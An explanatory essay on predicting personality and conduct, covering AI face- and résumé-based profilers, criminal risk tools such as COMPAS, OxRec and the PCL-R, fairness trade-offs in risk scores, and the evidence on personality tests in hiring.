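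Some programs predict how strangers rate a person's personality, rather than the person's own answers. Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining First Impressions*, describe a competition to predict personality from short YouTube clips of people talking to a camera. The "correct" scores came from strangers who had watched the clips. The strangers also judged whom they would invite to a job interview, and their ratings of personality accounted for about 91% of the variation in those judgments. A program trained on such data learns to predict whom strangers like the look of. It can legitimately be used to study the bias of human interviewers, which Escalante and colleagues say is the purpose of their work. They reject systems that might "dislike a person's face and deny them a job interview".

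In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), the economists Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue ran a face-reading program on the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 people with MBAs. They called the resulting personality scores the "Photo Big 5". The scores predicted the rank of people's business schools, their pay, their seniority and how their careers progressed. The economists warn that using such scores in hiring raises ethical concerns about discrimination.

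Critics say this kind of work revives physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face, which once lent false authority to racism. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov attacked a Chinese study whose program could supposedly tell convicted criminals from other men by their photographs. In the study's printed examples, the men without convictions seemed to smile faintly. The program may have learned to detect a smile, or some other difference between the two sources of photographs, rather than the criminal facial features its makers claimed to have discovered.

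The Photo Big 5's ability to predict careers, which its defenders can cite, isn't enough to show that it reads character. A photograph may contain honest clues, such as whether somebody combed their hair, but a program can also predict careers from traits that people only seem to have. *Background Hardly Matters* (2019) points out that these apparent traits strongly affect how others behave towards people, though they need not match the traits people do have. If managers promote people who look dependable, a program that detects dependable-looking faces will predict promotions, even if those people are no more dependable than anyone else. Using the program to hire would then repeat the managers' prejudice under the name of measurement.

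The critique is strongest against claims about bones and skin, which also carry information about race and sex. It is weaker against clues that people control, such as grooming, though a flattering professional portrait costs money. It applies differently to text, because at least part of the evidence is what someone chose to say.

### From score to trait to outcome

Employers and insurers usually want to know people's traits so they can predict who will stay in a job or crash a car. AI infers traits only weakly, and traits only weakly predict these outcomes, so predictions that rely on both steps are very weak.

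Suppose that an inferred score for conscientiousness correlates at 0.4 with the trait, and that the trait correlates at 0.2 with good performance in some job. These numbers are illustrative, though a correlation of 0.4 would be near the top of what has been achieved with zero-shot models. Suppose also that the score is linked to performance only through the trait. Then someone one standard deviation above the mean on the score will, on average, be 0.4 standard deviations above it on the trait, and so 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 standard deviations above it on performance. The score therefore correlates with performance at only 0.08.

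The formula for medians shows how little this is, again assuming normally distributed measures:

| Link | Correlation | Chance that someone above the median on the first is above it on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Score and trait | 0.4 | 63.1% |
| Trait and performance | 0.2 | 56.4% |
| Score and performance | 0.08 | 52.5% |

If an employer filled 500 jobs by picking at random from 1,000 applicants, about 250 of those hired would be in the better half of the applicants. Hiring the 500 with the highest scores would raise that number only to about 263, so about 237 applicants from the better half would still be rejected.

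This reasoning assumes that the score is linked to performance only through the trait. Without that assumption, correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 are mathematically consistent with any correlation between score and performance from about −0.82 to 0.98. So even if a vendor shows that its scores match a questionnaire and that the questionnaire predicts good work, someone still has to test directly whether the scores predict good work.

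Suppose somebody checks and finds that the score correlates with performance at 0.25. The trait can account for only 0.08 of that. A small excess would prove nothing, because researchers measure the trait with an imperfect questionnaire, which makes both links look weaker than they are. Dividing the product by the questionnaire's reliability corrects for this. With the reliabilities that Novikov and colleagues give, 0.08 becomes 0.09 to 0.12. A correlation of 0.25 is still far too high to come from the trait alone, so the score must also reflect something else.

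The extra information may be legitimate. A model might predict next month's stress from someone's diary because the diary mentions a divorce, which is a circumstance rather than part of the person's temperament. A model applied to work emails might use the writer's prompt replies to customers, which are a sample of conduct. But a score based on a photograph might gain its extra accuracy from race, age, good looks or the price of the photographer. In that case, an employer who tells a rejected applicant that she is not conscientious enough has given her a false reason, even if the score predicts performance as well as the vendor promised.

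## Does personality predict reoffending better than past conduct?

Most evidence from criminal courts suggests that past conduct predicts reoffending better than personality does. This is some of the best evidence on whether knowing someone's personality improves a forecast, because courts were using risk scores long before employers had software to score video interviews. But the comparison is easy to get wrong. COMPAS, the best-known tool, includes a long questionnaire about character that plays almost no part in the scores people argue about.

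### What goes into the scores

American judges use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, when deciding whom to release before trial. Advancing Pretrial's *How the PSA Works* lists the tool's nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, any other pending charge, earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent crimes, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. All but age concern conduct, although the two about charges rest on accusations, and none concerns temperament. *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a leaflet on the California courts' website, lists what the tool leaves out, including race, gender, income, education, home address, drug use and employment.

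COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, draws on 137 questions, which staff answer from criminal records or put to the defendant. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported in 2016 that these include how often the defendant got into fights at school, how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal". A reader of the form could conclude that COMPAS rates people as likely to reoffend because of their attitudes.

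The company's documentation suggests otherwise. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, used it to work out which groups of questions feed the two reoffending scores:

| Input | Any new crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Age now and age at first arrest | Yes | Yes |
| Work and education (12 questions) | Yes | Yes |
| Extent of criminal record (4) | Yes | No |
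| Alcohol and drugs (10) | Yes | No |
| Breaking probation and similar rules (5) | No | Yes |
| History of violence (9) | No | Yes |
| Personality and attitudes | No | No |

Each score therefore uses 26 of the questions and two ages. The work and education questions, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, mostly describe circumstances.

Northpointe names criminal associates as a main factor in the general score in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), but Rudin's list does not include them. The formula may have changed, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. Outsiders cannot check because the company keeps its calculations secret.

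According to the same guide, thirteen of the personality questions form a "criminal personality" scale covering impulsiveness, lack of guilt, selfishness, dominance, risk-taking and temper. Northpointe calls this a measure of need, meant to help probation officers plan treatment. For example, someone who scores high might agree to keep a journal for five days of what they thought and did when angry, and bring it to the next appointment. The question about "sweet talking" people is part of this scale, so a defendant who lies about it will look less manipulative but won't lower his recidivism score.

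Such scales can still influence a decision. A 2016 *COMPAS Risk Assessment* for a parole applicant, from the New York State Department of Corrections and Community Supervision, listed "Negative Social Cognitions" and "Low Self Efficacy/Optimism" on the same form as his risk of violence. Someone reading the form could consider them together even if the formula doesn't.

Age can change the score considerably. Northpointe's guide describes an imaginary man of 51 with five earlier arrests, three of them for assault or domestic violence. He scores 3 out of 10 for violent reoffending, partly because he was first arrested at 33. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8. The company also warns that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of breaking supervision rules can score high without ever having been arrested for violence. These results don't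 depend on personality, but they do depend partly on things other than conduct, such as age and unemployment.

### The psychopathy checklist

COMPAS scores barely use personality, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well personality predicts reoffending. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) allows a better test because it rates both personality and antisocial behaviour in the same people. A trained evaluator interviews the offender, reads the file and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. One group of items covers interpersonal and emotional traits, such as glibness, grandiosity, callousness and lack of remorse. The other covers an antisocial way of life, including early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency and breaches of parole. According to *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of Mexican prisoners, the PCL-R is one of the two instruments that forensic practitioners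 in Britain and the United States use most to assess the risk of violence.

Single studies disagree about which group of items better predicts violence, as *Pharmacotherapy of Primary Impulsive Aggression in Violent Criminal Offenders* notes. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give a clearer answer. *A Large-Scale Meta-Analysis Relating the Hare Measures of Psychopathy to Antisocial Conduct* (2008), by Leistico, Salekin and colleagues, pooled 95 studies of nearly 16,000 people, covering both reoffending and misconduct in institutions. It measured effects with *d*, the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, and found a *d* of 0.60 for the antisocial items and 0.38 for the personality items. If scores follow a bell curve, these equal AUCs of about 0.66 and 0.61.

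Even that comparison overstates how much the personality items add. Callous people tend to have longer records, so a high callousness score predicts crime partly because it indicates a record. Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues (2010) separated the two in *Do Core Interpersonal and Affective Traits of PCL-R Psychopathy Interact with Antisocial Behavior and Disinhibition to Predict Violence?* Using data on 10,555 people, they estimated how well each group of items predicted violence after accounting for the other. The antisocial items had a unique effect of 0.40, against 0.11 for the personality items. They also tested the popular idea that people with a violent record are especially dangerous if they have a cold personality, and found no such interaction.

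Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) reached a similar result in *The Efficacy of Violence Prediction*, which compared nine risk tools and their parts across 28 reports. Nearly all of them predicted violence moderately and about equally well. The exception was the PCL-R's interpersonal and emotional items, which did no better than chance among men.

This is strong evidence against using callousness or charm to forecast violence, but it doesn't fully separate personality from conduct, because the antisocial items include impulsivity, irresponsibility and a need for stimulation, which are traits. *Incremental Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist Facet Scores* (Walters, Knight and colleagues, 2008) addresses this by splitting the checklist into four parts, with the impulsive lifestyle items in one and the record of antisocial behaviour in another. Across six samples, adding the record to the other three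 parts regularly improved prediction, while adding those three to the record rarely did.

Part of the record's advantage may be that it is easier to score. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The effect was larger on the PCL-R than on a tool that mostly counts past offences. Evaluators have more discretion in judging whether a man lacks remorse than in counting his convictions. Remorse might predict reoffending better if it could be measured perfectly, but courts have to rely on existing measures.

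Northpointe's guide cites research that found a bigger role for personality. A 1996 meta-analysis by Paul Gendreau and colleagues placed antisocial personality among the five strongest risk factors for crime. But measures of antisocial personality often ask about past misconduct, so some of their accuracy may come from a person's record.

### Age and a count of convictions

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested how much a long questionnaire adds to a short record, using data on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, which uses such a questionnaire, correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested for a new crime within two years in 65.4% of cases. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was right in 66.8%. Always guessing "no" would have been right in about 55%, so both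 methods improved on that by only about 10 to 12 percentage points.

They also showed online workers short descriptions of 1,000 defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and criminal history. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority's prediction was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same cases.

Later work confirmed the result about simple formulas. A team that included Cynthia Rudin, a critic of COMPAS's secrecy, found a rule short enough to memorise that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) compared models based on age and criminal history with COMPAS and the PSA on data from Florida and Kentucky. Several simple models were more accurate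 than either.

The result about ordinary people held up less well. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) came close to Dressel and Farid's result under the original conditions, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each guess whether they were right, and judges seldom get such quick feedback.

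Dressel and Farid found that adding information about work, education and drug use to age and criminal record did not visibly improve predictions of reoffending. Some people cite this as proof that 137 questions about a person's life and character add nothing to those two facts, but the general COMPAS score leaves out personality. The study therefore could not test whether a good measure of impulsiveness would have helped, though the PCL-R studies suggest that the gain would be small.

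### How COMPAS could look both fair and unfair

ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS was that its mistakes fell unequally on Black and white defendants. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared the scores with what happened over the next two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
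|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Northpointe replied with the last row, which shows that a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Both sides had correct figures but disagreed about which kind of equality matters. A tool usually cannot provide both kinds when the groups have different base rates.

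An invented example shows why. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of the people a tool flags will reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend. By these two measures, the tool treats the groups the same.

Of the 1,000 people in Group A, 500 will reoffend, and the tool flags 300 of them. They make up 60% of everyone it flags in the group, so it flags 500 people in all, 200 of whom will not reoffend. Group A has 500 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate, the share of them whom the tool flags, is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

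In Group B, only 200 people will reoffend. The tool correctly flags 120 of them and wrongly flags 80 other people, for 200 flags in all. Since 800 people in the group won't reoffend, the false positive rate is only 10%.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published the general formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If *p* is the base rate, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, then

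false positive rate = *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *v* and *s* both at 0.6, the false positive rate is 0.4 × *p*/(1 − *p*), so it rises with the base rate even if nobody treats the groups differently. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Group A, but then a flag would mean a different level of risk in each group.

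The formula applies whatever information the tool uses, so a judge who used only convictions, or only a personality test, would face the same conflict. Dressel and Farid's online workers saw no personality data and, in the first experiment, did not know anyone's race. Their false positive rate was still 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, compared with 40% and 25% for COMPAS on the same people. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

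Rudin and colleagues also dispute ProPublica's separate claim that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records. ProPublica's analysis assumed that the score falls steadily with age, as Northpointe's documentation implies. But their reconstruction of the score suggests that it falls faster at younger ages, in which case a gap due to age could look like a gap due to race.

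The arithmetic does not justify a high false positive rate. "Reoffended" here means "was arrested again", so unequal policing can raise a group's measured base rate. And even if flags are equally reliable for everyone, that does not reduce the harm to a harmless man who is flagged and spends weeks in jail.

### *State v. Loomis*

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three risk scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, when refusing probation and sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

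Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. It noted that he could check his own answers and the public records used in the score. It also accepted that using sex made the tool more accurate, although the two sides disagreed about whether sex entered the formula or only determined whom COMPAS compared him with.

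But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community. Reports that contain the score must include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that it is based on group data, and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

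Northpointe itself writes in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* that its scales can identify groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual", and that it expects staff to disagree with the computer's assessment in about 10% of cases. These warnings help someone like Loomis less than they seem to, because a judge who learns that a score might be wrong still doesn't know whether it is wrong about this defendant, and the defendant cannot recalculate it.

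Loomis's lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court declined in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. Four months earlier, Chief Justice Roberts had written in *Buck v. Davis* that the law punishes people for what they do.

### The Dutch tool with swapped formulas

Outsiders can find mistakes in a published formula, but only if someone checks it. From 2018 the Dutch probation services used OxRec, a tool from Oxford University, when advising prosecutors and courts. They applied it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published in February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate found that the software had been wrong from the start.

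OxRec has thirteen inputs: sex, age, length of detention, current and past violent convictions, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Some of these measure conduct and many measure circumstances, but none is a personality scale. The inspectorate warned that using income and neighbourhood could lead to discrimination against people with a migrant background.

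The programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people not in prison. They had also entered a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse in the general forecast, where the developers' paper gives 0.571. Other faults came from adapting the tool. Oxford's researchers had trained it on Swedish prisoners, 30.75% of whom had a migrant background. The Dutch services did not want to count migration, so they gave everyone 30.75% of the points for it. They also had no data on severe mental illness, so the tool scored everyone as not having it and underestimated the risk for people with psychosis. The AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in a Dutch test before the launch.

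In a press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate said that the errors led to a wrong assessment in about a quarter of recommendations. Its full report gives 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. For general reoffending, the category was too low in 14% of cases and too high in 7%. Each "case" is a possible combination of answers, not a real person. The inspectors ran the correct and faulty versions of the tool on all 2.9 million or so combinations and counted each once, however rare it is in practice, so the true share of offenders whom the tool put in the wrong category could be higher or lower.

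Nobody knows how many sentences changed as a result. Probation officers could depart from the tool, but an internal podcast had told them that without OxRec their judgment was no better than tossing a coin. Their final judgment matched the risk tools in about 80% of cases, which might mean that they deferred to the tools or that they often agreed with them.

The services corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the government's response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). They planned to bring it back once they had made all the improvements, and the ministry expected to update parliament in the autumn. Meanwhile, officers assess the risk themselves and colleagues check their assessments.

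The suspension did not cover the tools that Dutch probation officers use for men suspected or convicted of sex offences. These include STATIC-99R, which is based mainly on past offences and facts about the victims, and STABLE-2007, which rates impulsiveness, hostility, loneliness and lack of concern for others. STABLE-2007 therefore comes much closer to judging personality. A low STABLE result lowers the STATIC risk category by one level, and a high result raises it by one. The inspectorate found no software errors in these tools, but pointed out that nobody had tested STABLE-2007 on Dutch offenders.

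STABLE-2007 is also the best evidence that traits can add to what a record predicts. In *STABLE-2007 Demonstrates Predictive and Incremental Validity in Assessing Risk-Relevant Propensities for Sexual Offending*, Brankley, Babchishin and Hanson (2021) pooled studies from several countries and found that adding STABLE-2007 improved on predictions from STATIC-99R alone. The improvement may not come entirely from traits, because the tool's thirteen items also cover friends, relationships and cooperation with probation officers. Still, a trained assessor who follows a man over months may learn something that his convictions do not reveal. This is very different from a program inferring his character from a short questionnaire or a photograph.

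### Predicting who will kill

Britain has studied how to predict homicide, a much harder forecast. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about the Homicide Prediction Project, which the prime minister's office had commissioned. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reported that the justice ministry was working with the Home Office and the police forces of London and Greater Manchester, using government and police data. In a reply quoted in Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025), the ministry described the project as a study to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide".

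The word "characteristics" could cover convictions, traits or much else. Statewatch objected to profiling people who might never kill anyone. The ministry said at the time that the project was for research only and used data on convicted offenders, and that a report would follow. The European Union's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits does not apply in Britain.

The researchers would face an extremely low base rate whatever information they chose. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 100,000 will kill someone, and that a test flags 90 of them and 5% of everyone else. This test would be far more accurate than COMPAS, OxRec or the PCL-R. But it would also flag 4,995 people who will never kill anyone, so it would be wrong about roughly 98% of the people it flagged.

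## Should employers select people by personality?

Britain could stop trying to predict who will kill without needing another forecast, but an employer with fifty applicants for one job has to choose between them. If it ignores their personalities, it will go by something else, such as where they studied or whether the manager enjoyed talking to them. A personality test is therefore an alternative to other ways of choosing, some of them bad.

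Hiring also differs from punishment because an employer who rejects an applicant isn't blaming her for anything. The employer may also have no relevant conduct to judge. A man awaiting sentence has committed at least one crime, but an eighteen-year-old looking for her first job may never have done anything that resembles the work.

Rejection is still a serious loss, especially if many employers use the same test. Aon, a consulting firm that sells tests to employers, says it gives more than 30 million assessments a year, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) to the US Federal Trade Commission. Aon advertises that one customer used its assessments to screen out 62% of applicants.

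### What predicts good work

Psychologists usually judge a hiring method by how strongly its results correlate with job performance, most often as rated by supervisors. For two decades their standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found a flaw in the statistics behind many of the figures and concluded that most methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The newer figures in the table come from a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Results vary between workplaces, so the last column gives a correlation that should be exceeded in about nine in ten workplaces.

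| Method | 1998 estimate | Newer estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Questionnaire about past experiences, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness at work | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
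| Conscientiousness in general | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by the same rules. Someone who scores in the top half on a structured interview has about a 64% chance of being in the top half of performers, by the formula for medians used earlier. The chance is about 57% for a general conscientiousness questionnaire and about 52% for years of experience. A later analysis of 113 studies from this century again lowered the estimated correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance, to 0.23.

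The highest-ranked methods are mostly specific to the job. Sackett and colleagues take this as support for using samples of behaviour rather than signs of a trait. Personality tests also predict performance better when they ask about behaviour at work. Asking people how careful they are at work predicts performance a little better than asking how careful they are in general, and for emotional stability, asking about work raises the correlation with performance from 0.09 to 0.23. This fits Mischel's finding that students' conscientiousness varied between types of situation but was stable within each.

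The job-specific methods also have a moral advantage, because people can study for a knowledge test or practise a task but can't become much more conscientious in the days before an interview. However, work samples and knowledge tests are useless for jobs that people learn after they're hired.

### The dispute over corrections

Researchers have adjusted every correlation in the table because supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of how well someone works. Sackett and colleagues generally assume that the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, so they divide the raw correlation by the square root of 0.60, or about 0.77. *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm, 2022) pooled 102 samples and found a raw correlation of 0.17 between conscientiousness and supervisors' ratings. Dividing by 0.77 gives 0.22, almost the same as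 the 0.21 in the table.

The argument is about a second adjustment, for range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will all be similar, and the test will seem to predict less among them than it would among all the applicants. If *r* is the correlation among employees, and applicants' scores are *U* times as spread out as employees' scores, the corrected correlation is

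*Ur* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²).

With *r* = 0.20 and *U* = 1.5, this gives 0.29.

That answer is right if the company hired people by their scores. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people who already had the job, and employers had almost never used the test to choose them. Their scores would usbe nearly as spread out as applicants' scores, so *U* would be close to 1 and the correlation would stay at about 0.20. Earlier researchers had estimated *U* from the minority of studies that tested applicants, then applied that estimate to all the studies. Sackett and colleagues make no correction unless they have a sound basis for estimating *U*.

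In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth object that range restriction can also matter among existing employees, for instance if the employer originally chose them by a similar method. Sackett and colleagues agree, but say this would require the two methods to correlate above 0.70 and the employer to have hired no more than one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study met both conditions. But leaving out a correction because the data are missing is still a guess, and the true figures may be somewhat higher than Sackett and colleagues' figures.

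The outcome of the dispute matters more for cognitive ability tests, whose figure fell by 0.20 in the revision, than for conscientiousness, whose figure fell by 0.10. An employer choosing between a personality questionnaire and a structured interview can ignore it, because the interview predicts performance much better on either set of figures.

### How much does personality add?

Once an employer has the results of five other selection methods, a conscientiousness test barely changes the forecast of job performance. Sackett and colleagues estimated the best weights for combining it with structured interviews, integrity tests, questionnaires about past experiences, cognitive ability tests and situational judgment tests, which ask what the applicant would do in an imagined situation. The structured interview got a weight of 0.39 and the conscientiousness test got −0.04. Even with the older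 validity figures, the conscientiousness test got only 0.09.

Character may still matter at work. Integrity tests got a weight of 0.28, and they probably capture much of what is useful in a conscientiousness score. Some of these tests also ask how often applicants have misbehaved, so part of their value may come from conduct. Few employers use all six methods, and a shop that hires cashiers after a ten-minute chat might still learn something from a personality questionnaire, because an unstructured interview predicts performance about as weakly as general conscientiousness does.

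### Faking

The figures for personality tests come mostly from employees who filled in a questionnaire for research. They already had their jobs and so had little reason to lie, whereas applicants want to look good. Watrin and colleagues cite studies in which 30 to 50% of applicants faked their answers, and report that only about 12% of the studies they reviewed tested real applicants and measured their performance later. Conscientiousness correlated with performance at 0.14 among applicants and 0.18 among employees. Only ten of the samples consisted of applicants, so the difference could be due to chance.

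Even a few applicants who fake their answers can badly distort hiring when an employer takes only the top scorers. In an example from Watrin and colleagues, three people out of a hundred fake their answers and take all three vacancies, so everyone hired has a false score even though the other 97 may have answered honestly. When researchers tell people to fake, their faked scores correlate with their honest ones at less than 0.50, although faking by real applicants seems to change the ranking less. Some psychologists think that faking doesn't reduce a test's ability to predict performance. Working out what an employer wants to hear may be a useful skill, but a test that rewards it is no longer measuring conscientiousness.

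The studies of job performance that Watrin and colleagues pooled all appeared by 2020, before applicants could paste a questionnaire into a chatbot and ask how a reliable employee would answer. If only a few applicants do this, they may rise to the top of the list, but if everyone does, the scores will bunch together near the maximum and the employer will learn almost nothing from them. Similarly, software that infers personality from a cover letter may be describing the chatbot that wrote it. Employers can still watch someone do a task in person, but a task that applicants complete at home is no better protected against chatbots than a questionnaire.

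### How software produces a trait score

Some video interview systems start from a questionnaire. Aon's personality test, ADEPT-15, asks applicants how far they agree with statements about themselves. According to Legal Dive, a legal news site, Aon's video tool, vidAssess-AI, uses AI to find remarks in applicants' answers that match the traits in ADEPT-15. Other systems give scores that sound like judgments of character. Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) describes a 2023 lawsuit in which an applicant to the pharmacy chain CVS alleged that its video interviews scored people on "reliability, honesty, and integrity". He argued that this broke a Massachusetts law against making applicants take lie detector tests.

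Software can also score a recorded interview without rating personality traits. Suppose an applicant says that she checked an order twice because the last one had gone out wrong. The software could count this as a sign of conscientiousness, or compare her answer with what a good worker in that job would do. The second approach is closer to a structured interview, and researchers are testing automated scoring as a way to give such interviews to many people.

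Text-based profilers assess applicants without asking them any questions. Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial systems, use machine learning to score a person's résumé or LinkedIn profile on DiSC (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness). Humantic AI also gives Big Five scores. An employer can then rank applicants by how closely they match an "ideal candidate", who may be an existing employee. Crystal's four scores always add up to 100%, so an applicant can score higher for dominance only by scoring lower for something else. According to the DiSC website, its scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

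### An audit of two profilers

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, tested whether these scores stay the same when nothing relevant about the applicant has changed. They collected résumés and LinkedIn profiles from 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, bought memberships of both services and ran the material through them between November 2020 and September 2021. The table gives the range, across traits, of correlations between the original and new scores.

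| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Same résumé scored a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

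Rhea and colleagues used 0.90 as the minimum acceptable correlation for decisions about individuals. That is a demanding standard, and scores on an ordinary Big Five questionnaire often fall short of it when people retake the test after a few weeks. People may also have edited their LinkedIn profiles over several months. But a résumé's file format has no bearing on its owner's personality, and with Crystal, two students' steadiness scores roughly doubled, from about 30 to about 60, when the résumé was a PDF instead of plain text. Two other students' scores roughly halved.

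The difference between résumés and LinkedIn profiles matters more in practice. People may present themselves differently in each, but both companies let employers compare applicants scored from a résumé with applicants scored from a LinkedIn profile. The Humantic AI figures in that row come from only 27 students, because the researchers had to exclude anyone whose résumé mentioned LinkedIn. When the software found a LinkedIn address and an email address in the same document, it linked them permanently. After that, even a page containing only the email address produced the same personality profile. In one case, the software linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference.

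Humantic AI noticed the audit and offered to collaborate, but the researchers declined to stay independent. They did not test whether the scores predicted performance, and both companies may have changed their software since 2021. But a score that depends on the file format cannot be a sound reason to reject anyone. An employer who buys such a system should ask to see the same test repeated on the current version.

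### When a test resembles a diagnosis

A stable score can still be unfair to disabled people. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation over Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU argues that Emotify may screen out qualified autistic people because it closely resembles tests clinicians use to diagnose autism. It also argues that Emotify probably counts as a medical examination or a question about disability, which federal and California law forbid before a conditional job offer.

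The ACLU made a similar argument in its 2024 complaint about Aon. According to Legal Dive, one statement on Aon's ADEPT-15 test reads, "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." An autistic applicant who honestly agrees may lower her chance of getting the job. Aon replied that its assessments follow industry practice and official guidelines, and that its clients use them alongside other checks. In its marketing, Aon also cites a case in which applicants who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who did not. That evidence is relevant, but "disabilities" includes conditions as different as deafness and depression, so a similar overall rate could hide a much lower rate for autistic people.

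One lawsuit directly challenges this personality test. In December 2025, Dustin Jones, who has autism, post-traumatic stress disorder and other diagnoses, sued Aon and MarketStar, a company that runs sales teams for other firms. According to his *Class Action Complaint* (2025), he took ADEPT-15 and a cognitive test in 2023 when applying for a job as a sales engineer, work he had done elsewhere for four years. He alleges that the tests discriminate by race and disability and that Aon has never studied their effect on people with conditions like his. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had dismissed his charge, which left him free to sue. Jones also had interviews, which he says went well, so he will have to show that the test scores contributed to his rejection.

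Employers can answer that some jobs require people to read emotions. Sackett and colleagues estimate that scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence correlate with job performance at about 0.22. But an average across many jobs and applicants doesn't show that a particular autistic applicant would do badly. She may have learned to ask customers how they feel instead of guessing from their faces. She could show this in a practice conversation with a customer, but not on a test that asks only about faces.

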